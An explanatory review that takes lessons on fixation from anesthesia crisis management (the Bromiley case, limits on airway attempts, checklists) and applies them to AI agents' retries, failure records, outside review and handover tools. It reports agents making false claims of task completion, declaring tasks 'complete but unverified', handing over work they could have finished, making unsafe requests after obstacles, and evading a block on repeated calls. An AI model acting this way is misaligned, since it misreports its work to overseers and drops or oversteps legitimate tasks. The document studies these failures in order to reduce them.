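The *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* set out four plans in a fixed order. The team first tries to pass a breathing tube, then tries a supraglottic airway, then a facemask. If all three fail, it makes an emergency opening in the front of the neck. The recommendations are based on 1,241 papers and several rounds of expert consensus.

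The society's drills allow at most "3 + 1" attempts at intubation, with the extra attempt kept for when help arrives. The team should change something each time, such as the patient's position or the instrument, and can declare failure even after the first attempt. The team announces failure aloud so that everyone knows the plan has changed. It also opens the kit for the neck incision while still trying the supraglottic airway, which makes switching plans quicker and may make people less reluctant to switch.

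With a limit on attempts, doctors don't have to decide under stress whether to try again, a decision they make badly. One more attempt can always look reasonable, especially when the last one nearly worked. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation reported in its newsletter in 2025 that US guidelines also advise three or fewer attempts, and that repeated attempts reduce the chance of later success and lead to worse outcomes. Some of that association must arise because patients with difficult airways need more attempts and also tend to do worse.

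Elaine Bromiley's death in 2005 shows why a written guideline is not enough. She was 37 and went to a clinic for routine sinus surgery. After she was asleep, the anesthetist could not insert a supraglottic airway and could hardly get any air into her lungs. Two consultant anesthetists and a surgeon kept trying to intubate her while her oxygen saturation stayed at or below 40 percent for about 20 minutes. She died 13 days later.

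*Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005) found that the doctors had not followed the society's existing guidelines. The problem with her airway was obvious, so they were fixated on a plan rather than a diagnosis. Those who came to help joined in the same plan. The equipment for a surgical airway was ready, and Harmer thought the doctors present could easily have made one, though he could not be certain it would have saved her. According to a timeline her husband, Martin Bromiley, later compiled, a nurse announced that the equipment was available and the doctors ignored this.

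Harmer wrote that the doctors "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time". He suggested that in any emergency one person should keep records and call out how much time has gone by. Enforcing a limit on attempts also takes someone in this role, because the doctor holding the instrument may lose count.

### A different operator

Doctors can also follow the rule to change something by letting a colleague make the next attempt. *Structured correction after difficult direct laryngoscopy during prehospital rapid sequence intubation* (2026) covers 2,431 intubations by a physician-staffed helicopter emergency service. In 604 of them the team made at least one correction, and 578 of those (95.7 percent) succeeded. Most corrections were simple, such as suctioning fluid out of the way or pressing on the larynx. The study did not compare these attempts with unchanged ones, so it is unclear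 whether the corrections were responsible for the success.

The team changed the operator in 47 cases, but this was the sole correction in only 15, too few to show how much a new operator helps. *Guidelines on strategies for the universal implementation of videolaryngoscopy* cites Goto and colleagues (2015), who followed patients in Japanese emergency departments and found that repeated attempts by a single operator were associated with lower success. This is consistent with a benefit from changing operators, but the study was observational, so the difference could also come from which patients and hospitals had a second operator available.

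Even a clear benefit would not settle the question about fixation, because a new operator may succeed through better technique without anyone having changed their mind about the patient.

### Results for courses and checklists

Howard and colleagues tested whether the course was feasible and acceptable to anesthesiologists. Participants found it intense and helpful. The residents in the first course scored significantly higher on written tests of crisis management afterward, but the experienced anesthesiologists in the second did not. They may have already known more of the material. Written tests also can't show what someone will do in an emergency.

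The best evidence is on checklists. Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists for Surgical Crises* (2013) describes two studies by Atul Gawande and his colleagues, who wrote checklists for 12 kinds of operating-room crisis. In a 2011 pilot, teams missed 24 percent of critical steps without the checklists and 4 percent with them. In a larger trial (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013), 17 teams from three hospitals managed 106 simulated crises. Each team had the checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 23 percent of steps from memory and 6 percent with the checklists.

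This is a large effect, and it can't be due to better teams getting the checklists, because the trial compared each team with itself. But the trial measured adherence, not diagnosis. In the Logsdail case, a team could have completed every step on a checklist for anaphylaxis and still left the tube in her esophagus. A checklist that starts from a sign, such as low oxygen, is more likely to help because it can lead the team through several causes. To test this, researchers would have to start teams on a wrong diagnosis and record how long they keep it.

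Evidence that crisis resource management training carries over to real patients is limited. *Transfer of learning and patient outcome in simulated crisis resource management* (Boet et al., 2014) concluded from a small number of studies that simulator skills carry over to clinical work, but only one study found a clear effect on deaths. Fung and colleagues (2015) reviewed 12 studies of training for mixed teams. One found significantly better team behavior at work, and two found lasting reductions in harm to patients after a single course.

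A more recent review, *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (2026), reports that studies in nursing education still usually assess transfer over short periods or by asking participants. These results are compatible with a real benefit but don't show which part of the training produced it. Patient outcomes could improve through faster treatment or clearer communication without any change in fixation.

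Simulator experience also doesn't guarantee good performance later. In *Simulation-based Assessment of the Management of Critical Events by Board-certified Anesthesiologists*, qualified doctors completed about 80 percent of the critical steps in simulated emergencies, and about a quarter received a low overall rating. Those with earlier simulation experience did not get higher ratings. The doctors were not randomly assigned to have that experience, so this is weak evidence against training, but it doesn't support the idea that past sessions are enough.

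### Results for fixation itself

Teamwork can improve without a clear drop in fixation. Prakash and colleagues reviewed 70 simulated emergencies managed by 25 Australian doctors in their first year after graduation. Over the year, the doctors' leadership, communication and use of resources improved, but their situational awareness, the skill closest to noticing that a diagnosis no longer fits, did not change significantly.

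The researchers found anchoring, defined as fixating early on one feature of the case, in 75.7 percent of sessions. The odds of anchoring changed by a factor of 0.84 as the year went on (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.07), which is consistent with a modest improvement or none. Anchoring was associated with later diagnosis, but the doctors still reached the right answer in about 85 percent of sessions, so many who anchored must have recovered. The study had no untrained comparison group, so a year of hospital work could explain the better teamwork.

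In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025) ran a randomized test of whether a misleading handover causes fixation. They gave 34 South African doctors a patient whose breathing tube was blocked by mucus, the same problem Rudolph's residents faced. Half the doctors read that the patient had been healthy, and the other half read that the patient had poorly controlled asthma, which points toward bronchospasm. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

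That result is weaker than it sounds, because 240 seconds was also the longest time the study could record: the patient's oxygen began to fall at 120 seconds and the simulation ended at 360. At least half of the doctors in each group reached that limit, so the study could not have detected a further delay caused by the handover. Some other results hint at an effect. The doctors who read about asthma took a median of 144 seconds to suction the tube, compared with 73 seconds for the others, and 9 of 17 considered the right diagnosis, compared with 12 of 17. Neither difference was statistically significant.

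The control group is more informative because eight of its 17 doctors named bronchospasm as their leading diagnosis even though nobody had mentioned asthma, compared with nine in the other group. Only 13 of all 34 doctors removed the blocked tube. So a colleague who hasn't heard the team's diagnosis may still reach the same wrong one, because the colleague and the team have all learned to expect the common cause. Withholding the diagnosis from a helper prevents one person's certainty from spreading, but it doesn't prevent a mistake that most doctors would make on their own.

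One reason to expect this is that knowledge and experience can themselves cause fixation, by making a familiar answer come to mind first. Ortega and Nasrullah cite *No simple fix for fixation errors* for this point. They consider awareness of fixation the most important remedy and recommend teaching it through examples and simulation. But awareness may come too late. In Ferreira's study, 12 of the 17 doctors who read about asthma said afterwards that the handover had misled them, yet only six had removed the tube.

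The practices are therefore plausible, and real cases support some of them, but researchers have mostly tested them as part of a course or measured something other than fixation. Each practice also depends on a condition that a team can check beforehand.

| Practice | Condition it depends on | How it fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated re-evaluation | The treatment has a predictable effect, and there is time to see it | The doctor explains the lack of improvement away, or gives up too early |
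| Ruling out the worst case | The team knows a quick, reliable test for it | Nobody looks at the carbon dioxide trace |
| Cognitive aid read aloud | Someone is free to read it, and it covers more than the suspected cause | The team carries out the right steps for the wrong problem |
| Calling for help early | The helper has room to question the plan | The helper joins in the failing plan |
| A colleague who has not heard the diagnosis | The colleague examines the patient independently and doesn't share the same first guess | Two people make the same mistake separately |
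| Deliberate pause | The patient is stable, and someone calls the pause | The team carries on, or loses time the patient doesn't have |
| Limit on airway attempts | Someone other than the operator counts, and the next plan is ready | Attempts continue while the equipment for the next plan lies unused |

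## Changing prompts and failure records between attempts

After a failed attempt, a developer can let the agent keep its transcript, give it a shorter record or start it over with no record, and can also give it new instructions. The best evidence favors keeping the record for strong agents. Small models may do better with a description of the failed call than with its exact text.

### Quoting, describing or deleting the failed call

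Recording a failed call makes a small model more likely to write it again, and Gumaan tested several remedies for this. One replaced the call and its error message with a short description, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted. Averaged over six models, this removed 76 percent of the rise in the failed call's log-probability. On the two models where Gumaan also tested a bare note that attempt 1 had failed, that note worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to the probability.

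Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks for up to six steps each. The model always chose the most likely next token.

| Record after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
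| A short description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Nothing (failed step deleted) | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The call and its error, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| A short description, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. The deletion restored the context that had produced the call, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same call again. The 80 percent figure is close to the maximum, because a run in which the same call fails six times contains only five repeats.

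Repetition fell with the instruction not to repeat, but a fall of that size could be chance. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, for reasons Gumaan could not identify. Blocking exact repeats cut repetition sharply, but the model solved no more tasks. In one run, the blocked model kept its wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which avoided an exact repeat without changing its approach.

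### The case for starting afresh

An early argument for clean restarts came from Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*. They had 18 models repair their own answers to short Python exercises, and described the effectiveness of repair at attempt $t$ as

$$E(t)=E_0e^{-\lambda t}$$

A larger $\lambda$ means faster decay. For the model phi4:14b, $\lambda$ was about 0.77, so repair lost half its effectiveness in 0.9 attempts and 80 percent in 2.1. Most models lost 60 to 80 percent of their repair effectiveness within two or three attempts.

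Models solve the easy problems first and leave the harder ones, so the decay alone doesn't show that failures harm later attempts. A better test is whether restarting helps when the total number of attempts stays the same. Adnan and Kuhn kept the limit at six attempts and cleared the conversation at one of two points on each model's curve. This improved the final score in 16 of 18 comparisons across nine models, most of them small. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6 to 82.3 percent.

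Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, modeled the supposed harm mathematically. A task has $T$ steps, and every step must succeed. The chance of an error at each step is $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and rises to $\varepsilon_1$ once the context contains a failure. The chances of completing one attempt are then

$$p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T, \qquad p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

With up to $K$ attempts, the chance of success is

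$$\text{with the record: } 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}, \qquad \text{clean restarts: } 1-(1-p_0)^K$$

Yang applied this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of a set of software issues on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. Solving the first formula for $p_1$ gives 0.113, so a retry would be about one-seventh as likely to succeed as a first attempt. With clean restarts, the agent would solve 98.6 percent within three attempts.

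The model fits the data almost exactly, but only because Yang chose $p_1$ to reproduce the 81.2 percent. A model without contamination fits equally well. Suppose Verdent can solve 81.2 percent of the issues, with a 93.7 percent chance on each attempt, and can never solve the rest. It would then solve 76.1 percent on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three, even with clean restarts.

Yang's comparison data support this alternative. Two other coding agents that did start afresh each time solved only 49.5 and 44.1 percent of tasks within five attempts, while the formula for clean restarts predicts 86.7 and 79.0 percent. Yang attributes that gap to differences in task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's results. The model's proof that clearing the context always helps assumes that the record raises the error rate, which is the point in dispute.

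### When the record helps

In *LEAF*, keeping the history helped all four models tested with and without it. On the tasks that reset between attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 percent within three attempts with its history and 62 percent when it retried without memory. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79 percent with its history and 58 percent without it. The gains were smaller for Sonnet 5.5 (12.7 percentage points) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (10.8 percentage points).

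By Yang's method, the memory-free retries would count as severely contaminated, although there was no record to contaminate them. GPT-6 Astra solved 45 percent on the first attempt, so these retries imply a $p_1$ of about 0.17. With the history, $p_1$ is about 0.50, slightly higher than on the first attempt.

To find out which part of the history mattered, the researchers varied the record available for the two attempts after each of Opus 5.5's 57 failed first attempts.

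| Record available on retries | Solved within two attempts | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | 24 of 57 | 36 of 57 |
| Camera images, robot readings and verdicts | 20 of 57 | 29 of 57 |
| Camera images and verdicts | 13 of 57 | 22 of 57 |
| None | 11 of 57 | 14 of 57 |

The record in the second row leaves out the agent's own commands, reasoning and notes. If copying from them had been a serious problem for Opus 5.5, the model should have done better without them, but it solved fewer tasks. The researchers do not report the difference between the first two rows as statistically significant. Opus 5.5 clearly did better with either record than with none.

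Three differences may explain why the same kind of record helps in one study and causes repetition in another. The first is model size. Gumaan's free-running model had only half a billion parameters, and larger models may copy less and benefit more from the record. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) retested Qwen2.5 models on coding tasks they had failed to repair in five tries. They compared six fresh answers with a new round of repair in which the model saw its program annotated with the values each variable had taken. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 93 of 320 tasks with these traces and 84 with fresh answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 58 of 214 with traces and 34 with fresh answers. The traces also cut identical resubmissions from 28 to 8 percent across the four models, although the failed program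 stayed in the context.

The second difference is sampling. A clean restart can help only if the next attempt differs from the last. Gumaan's model had no source of variation, though Gumaan notes that sampling tokens in proportion to their probability would have added some. In *LEAF*, retries without memory recovered 14 of Opus 5.5's 57 failures, so those attempts did vary.

The third is the kind of failure. A robot learns that one end of a card is heavy only by moving it, and a retry without memory loses that evidence. In a programming competition, the problem statement already contains everything needed, so a failed program may reveal little new. On 449 such tasks, Adnan and Kuhn solved 29 with fresh answers and 22 with traces, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspect that many of these programs were based on a misunderstanding. If so, a trace only records the wrong idea in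 more detail. A record is therefore most useful when it contains facts that the agent can't get from the task description.

When an agent has several attempts left, a developer can use different methods on different attempts. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a lesson after each failure and sees it on the next attempt. On a simulated shopping site, this raised GPT-5.4 nano's success within six attempts from 39 to 55 percent but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50 to 46. In a separate test on 134 simulated household tasks, an agent that always saw its lessons solved 15 tasks that it missed when retrying without memory, but missed 13 that it solved without memory. Withholding the lessons on a random quarter of retries gave the highest score, 81.3 percent, compared with 76.1 when the agent always saw them.

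Bai and colleagues also had a model divide the remaining attempts among possible strategies. In one shopping task, it assigned three attempts to trying a different product, two to rechecking the current product's options, and none to repeating the failed purchase. This method outperformed retries without memory in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 17.0 points, though two of the gains could be due to chance.

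### Wrong explanations and out-of-date results

A written summary of a failure can preserve a wrong diagnosis. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried a puzzle about unscrewing bolts, some with a structured summary of the failure and its suspected causes. The summaries had no detectable effect on completion. The researchers read 24 of them, and none identified the true cause, which was that the agent had run out of free holes. A summary should therefore separate what happened from the agent's explanation of it.

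Accurate information can also mislead a model once it is out of date. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave models a correct program and asked whether it needed changes, with the option to return it as it was. Some received a current test report, and others received a failure report from an earlier, faulty version, presented as if it described the current program. A 14-billion-parameter model broke the program in 34 of 135 trials with the old report and in 4 of 135 with the current one.

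In one case, an earlier version of a cipher shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4. Someone had already corrected the shift, but a smaller model read the old report and changed it back to 12.

Neutral text of the same length also led the 14-billion-parameter model to break 17 programs, so part of the damage came from asking for a code review with a long text attached. Each test result should carry an identifier for the version of the code it describes, and the scaffold should discard results from any version but the current one. This rule would still have prevented all 34 failures. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) likewise found that correcting out-of-date text in the context worked better than warning the agent about it.

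Stricter protection can reduce the number of successful repairs. In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues combined the version check with a rule that each change must pass extra tests. The smaller model broke no correct programs, down from 13 of 135 without these rules, but it repaired only 93 of 135 faulty programs, down from 100.

### The LEAF-Lite rules

*LEAF* turns its findings into LEAF-Lite, a set of instructions added to the agent's prompt. The instructions don't mention any task or trap.

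The agent makes one or two small, reversible probes before an action it can't easily undo. In the task with the nearly invisible lid, it could lower the closed gripper slowly before releasing a cube. Opus 5.5 did this on a run when it knew about the lid. The gripper stopped about 2 centimeters above its target, and the agent then swept the lid off the box.

After each release, the agent looks at the scene again. Each time it completes a subgoal, it rechecks all the earlier ones and restores any that it has undone. Before declaring the task finished, it checks every condition in the instructions against a new observation.

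After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short factual note with its main commands, what it observed and the decisive choices it made. On the next attempt, it must change at least one of those choices, such as which object to move first or which end to grasp, and name what it changed. A change of speed or force doesn't count, and the agent may not return to a choice that has failed. It must also treat an unexpected stop or movement as a sign that one of its beliefs is wrong, and probe before continuing.

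The researchers compared LEAF-Lite with three other sets of instructions and memory procedures for robot agents. They tested all four with GPT-6.1-Sol in Codex on the same 120 task versions.

| Added procedure | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three | Tokens per run | Undone subgoals restored | False completion claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% | 5.0 million | 25% | 22% |
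| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 45.8% | 75.8% | 5.2 million | 25% | 22% |
| EmbodiedEvo | 49.2% | 79.2% | 5.3 million | 50% | 28% |
| RPent | 48.3% | 84.2% | 3.6 million | 33% | 28% |
| LEAF-Lite | 52.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 million | 60% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came on retries. The agent recovered from 33 of 63 failed first attempts (52 percent) without an added procedure, and from 45 of 57 (79 percent) with LEAF-Lite. The choice of basic scaffold made much less difference. Sonnet 5.5 solved between 49.2 and 54.2 percent of tasks within three attempts, whether it ran in Codex, Claude Code or DeepSeek Harness.

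The researchers did not test the five rules separately, but the comparison suggests that requiring a named change on each retry may help. RPent also has this rule, and it raised the three-attempt score by about nine points. SenseNova-RoboRSI keeps the whole conversation without such a rule, and it gained less than one point. However, RPent also starts a fresh session with a written summary after an unfinished attempt, so either the rule or the fresh session could have helped. Its result does show that an agent can start a new session without losing what it has learned.

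LEAF-Lite's gain may be smaller on other tasks or with other models. The researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on these same 40 tasks, and some of the suggested probes closely match the traps. For example, lowering a closed gripper can reveal a hidden lid, and lifting an object partway can reveal an off-center weight. The comparison also covers only one model.

A plain request to verify helped much less on visually subtle tasks. When the researchers told Opus 5.5 to check every goal condition, its success rose from 0 to 13 percent, compared with 88 percent when it knew the hidden cause. These figures can't be compared directly with LEAF-Lite's, which come from another model and the full range of tasks. The gain was small because an agent that believes a cube is resting on the floor of a box can look again and see what it expects. It needs to try an action whose result would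 differ if a lid were in the way.

### Comparison with crisis training

The rule to recheck every subgoal resembles the repeated re-evaluation that anesthesiologists practice in crisis resource management. But a doctor often knows what a treatment should do, while an agent facing a new problem has to predict the result itself. Its prompt should therefore require that prediction before the test.

LEAF-Lite also works somewhat like a cognitive aid. The prompt stays in the agent's context, so nobody has to find time to read it aloud. Unlike a medical memory aid such as DOPES, it doesn't list likely causes, but a developer could add a list for familiar systems. For the nightly database job described earlier, the list might include the address, the account, the network and the load.

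The LEAF-Lite comparison has one advantage over the trial of operating-room checklists, because it measured whether the agent solved the problem.

### Could a forced change cause vagabonding?

An agent that must change something after every failure could start jumping between explanations. The danger is greatest when a correct approach fails because of a slip, such as a dropped object. Suppose the agent gives its current choice a probability $c$ of being right, and a slip ruins a fraction $s$ of attempts even when it is. A wrong choice always fails. After one failure, the probability that the choice was right is

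$$\frac{cs}{cs+(1-c)}$$

If slips ruin 30 percent of attempts, an agent that was 60 percent confident in its choice should be only 31 percent confident after one failure, and a change makes sense. An agent that was 90 percent confident should still be 73 percent confident, and it should repeat the attempt more carefully. A strict ban on returning to a failed choice would stop the second agent from retrying what is probably the right answer.

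*LEAF* can't fully expose this danger because the obvious first strategy fails in every task, which favors a rule that forces a change. The rule can still hurt performance if the agent finds the right strategy and then drops the object, but the published scores don't separate those cases.

A better test would mix *LEAF*'s traps with tasks in which the first strategy is correct but a planned slip makes the first attempt fail. One group of agents would get all of LEAF-Lite, and another would get it without the forced change. Researchers would record the strategy switch rate $\rho$, the average number of tests completed per hypothesis $M$, and how often agents abandoned a correct choice. If the forced change causes vagabonding, $\rho$ should rise, $M$ should fall toward 1 or below, and agents should solve fewer of the tasks with planned slips. If $\rho$ rises on the traps while $M$ holds steady,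 the agents are changing their minds for better reasons.

Researchers should also check whether a diagnosis came before each change of strategy. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of command-line agents, reports success separately for changes that followed a diagnosis and changes that did not. The same split would show whether forcing a change leads agents to investigate or merely to try something else.

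### A sample prompt and failure record

The prompt below combines the lessons of these studies and relaxes the ban on returning to a failed choice. Nobody has tested this wording.

> Before each important action, write down the result you expect and a result that would count against your explanation. If the action is hard to undo, run a small, safe test first. Stay within your permissions. After each change, check the new result and confirm that earlier work is still intact. After a failure, complete the failure record. Then look for a choice that every failed attempt shared, and test it. Change it unless the test supports it. You may repeat a choice if you have evidence that the attempt failed because of a slip. Complete at least one informative test of an explanation before you drop it.

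For the nightly database job, the record after the load monitor showed an idle database might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Job settings saved at 02:05 |
| Attempts | One run with a 30-second limit and two with 120 seconds |
| Results | All three timed out before connecting |
| Other observations | Load monitor at 02:12: database almost idle |
| Same in every attempt | Database address, account, batch size |
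| Explanation, not confirmed | Database overloaded; the idle reading counts against this |
| Next test | Compare the job's database address with the one on the load monitor |
| What the result would mean | Different addresses: correct the job's address. Same address: test the network next |

The line for what stayed the same includes the wrong address, even though nobody suspects it yet.

For a small model, the scaffold, rather than the model, should write the factual lines of the failure record and describe failed calls without quoting them. A stronger agent can keep its full history alongside the record. In either case, the developer should compare the results with retries that have no memory of earlier attempts, using the same number of attempts and some randomness in sampling, because some failures disappear on a second try regardless of the record.

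## Outside review and handing the task over

An agent that has settled on a failing approach may stick to it even when someone asks it to reconsider, so developers can take the decision away from it. A reviewer can order a change of strategy, or a tool or fixed rule can end the run and pass the task to a human. Experiments support both methods, but reviewers can also disrupt runs that are going well, and agents sometimes hand over tasks they could have finished.

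### Human review of a training strategy

Agents that train language models rarely change strategy on their own, and Lim and colleagues tested whether a person could get them to. In their first experiment, the agent had to improve a model's score on a mathematics competition, and a reviewer had to approve its plan before training began. The agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The reviewer told it to keep that stage short and spend most of its time on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The agent agreed, and it skipped the supervised stage altogether when it found that the model could already produce the required answer format.

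So the agent could carry out a strategy it had not proposed, but it was just as reluctant to abandon the new one. Its runs reached their best score early, and most of the later training scored zero. It kept adjusting the learning rate and repeated attempts it had recorded as unsuccessful in its notes. It did not return to its best version or question the strategy.

The second experiment tested instructions given partway through a run. For each of three tests, Lim and colleagues took one finished run, went back to a saved version of the model, and told the agent to switch to a named alternative that used reinforcement learning. The agent did the rest itself in the time the original run had left. In a second branch from each saved version, they told the agent to reconsider its strategy but named no alternative.

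| Test | Agent's own continuation | Told to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School mathematics | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% |
| Programming | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| Mathematics competition | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The largest gain, 17.44 points, came from a run that was going unusually badly. Three other runs with the same resources and no human guidance averaged 77.3 percent on school mathematics and 62.8 percent on the programming test. After the instruction, one poor run improved but stayed below the unguided average, and another rose to match it. Lim and colleagues also chose the branch points and the alternatives after the original runs had finished, when they already knew that the agent's own approach would stall, which a supervisor watching a live run would not know.

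### The order and the idea

Asking the agent to reconsider its approach was not enough. In all three branches where it had to do so, it kept supervised fine-tuning and changed details such as the data mixture. On the programming test, this took nearly half of the remaining time and produced a worse model than the original run.

Naming an alternative may not be enough either. On the programming test, the agent's evaluator, a copy of the same model, repeatedly advised it to use reinforcement learning, but the agent never acted on that advice. The idea therefore did not depend on human knowledge, but the agent could treat the evaluator's advice as optional, whereas the human's message was an instruction.

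This suggests that the agent needed both a specific alternative and an order to use it. The comparison is indirect, though, because the advice and the instruction came in different runs. A better test would make the evaluator's proposal binding at a point fixed in advance, such as after three training runs without improvement. If that worked as well as the human's instruction, no person would have to watch the run.

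### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review far more work than a person, but it may share the first model's mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Reviewers then looked for the errors. Song scored each reviewer by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error.

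Claude scored 28.6 percent when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the session that had produced it. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 percent. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from the first. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had recommended fresh sessions as an easy improvement, and *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) reported a larger gap, with 28.6 percent in fresh sessions and 24.6 percent in the same session. But when Song audited the records, Song could not confirm that one set of same-session reviews was unedited model output. Without that set, most of the gap disappeared.

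Adding a different model looked more useful than switching to one. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 and 82 of 145), so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because a program matched reports to the planted errors partly by keywords, and the errors were in Korean while Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in one round in English.

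Whether the reviewer should see the first answer is a separate question. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studied models that read another model's answer and justification before giving their own. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right answering alone. Both models then reviewed answers by Haiku 5.5, of which 786 were right.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
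|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Two equally accurate models can therefore differ greatly as reviewers, and a developer has to count the right answers they spoil as well as the wrong ones they correct. Reading a weak first answer may also make a reviewer less accurate. When GPT-5.4-nano wrote the first answers, no reviewer got more than 78.0 percent right, although two of the three had scored 80.3 percent when answering alone. Bui and Mai caution that the two conditions differed in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of seeing the first answer.

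These reviewers checked finished texts and test answers, so neither study shows how well a second model corrects an agent's diagnosis during a run. Hiding the diagnosis from the reviewer also can't prevent a mistake that both would make independently. Some anesthesiologists, for example, suspected bronchospasm even without a misleading history. Discussion can make matters worse, as pairs of o4-mini models that discussed a failing investment as equals nearly always put more money into it.

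### When an interruption does harm

A reviewer can lower an agent's success rate even if it accurately predicts which runs will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that rated failing cases as riskier than successful ones about 94 percent of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. On questions that require combining several documents, these interruptions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0 percent to between 34.7 and 38.5 percent.

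The arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then

$$\text{change in success}=pr-(1-p)d, \qquad \text{which is positive when } p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. Intervening with a warning turned about 12 percent of the failures into successes and about 56 percent of the successes into failures. At those rates, the warning helps only if more than 82 percent of runs would fail without it. The expected gain is about 4.5 percentage points at a failure rate of 89 percent, but at 50 percent there would be a loss of 22 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warning raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

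The estimate of $d$ is rough because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without help. Vasudev and colleagues argue that $r$ and $d$ depend mostly on the agent, but they tested only these two simple interventions. Neither told the agent what to do instead, and Lim and colleagues' agent also gained little from an instruction that named no alternative. A reviewer with a specific and correct proposal might rescue more runs, so a developer should measure $r$ and $d$ for each pairing of agent and reviewer before using it.

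### A tool for handing over

Chen and colleagues gave the agents in ImpasseBench a tool that hands the task to a human by ending the run and filing a ticket. They told the agents to use it for lasting problems with the environment that the agents could not fix themselves. Each model attempted the same blocked tasks with and without the tool and instruction.

| Runs with a lasting obstacle | Without the tool | With the tool |
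|---|---:|---:|
| Calls after the evidence point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of the evidence point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Unsafe request after the evidence point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Adding the tool and the instruction had a large effect on what agents did after reaching the evidence point, but almost none on how soon they reached it. Chen and colleagues did not test the two separately. Agents could already end a run honestly without the tool, so the instruction may have mattered by telling them that stopping was acceptable. A group given a similar instruction but no new tool would show how much the instruction contributed.

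Shorter runs explain part of the fall in unsafe requests. If every call after the evidence point carried the same risk, the drop from 38.9 to 17.5 calls would have lowered the rate from 3.89 to about 1.75 percent, but the actual rate was 0.68 percent. The additions may have made agents less willing to overstep, or they may have ended runs before the late stage at which some agents overstep. They did not help every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made far fewer calls with the tool, yet it made unsafe requests in five runs with it and three without it.

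The benefit also depended on whether a model used the tool. Kimi K2.5 used up its budget in 87.1 percent of blocked runs without the tool and 13.8 percent with it. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7 percent of its blocked runs. It usually ended the others by declaring the task complete but unverified, so there was less wasted effort to prevent.

Some agents stopped too early. When a fault was temporary, GPT-5.6 Terra repaired 70.1 percent of tasks without the tool and 63.7 percent with it, or 13 fewer repairs in 204 runs. In nine runs it handed the task over without changing any code, although the environment would soon have recovered. Those nine runs cannot account for all 13 lost repairs, and the rest may be due to chance.

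All nine early handovers came from the 15 runs in which Terra's file editor failed first, and none came from runs in which the command line did. Terra might have produced working patches in some of those nine runs if it had continued. In 14 similar runs, Terra or Kimi continued after the editor failed first, and all 14 produced a patch, eight of which passed the tests.

### What the tickets left out

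A handover also has to give the recipient enough information to continue the work. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets without showing it which model had written them. It rated 74.1 percent sufficient to act on and the rest partly sufficient. Nearly every ticket described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done, what remained, and what it had tested.

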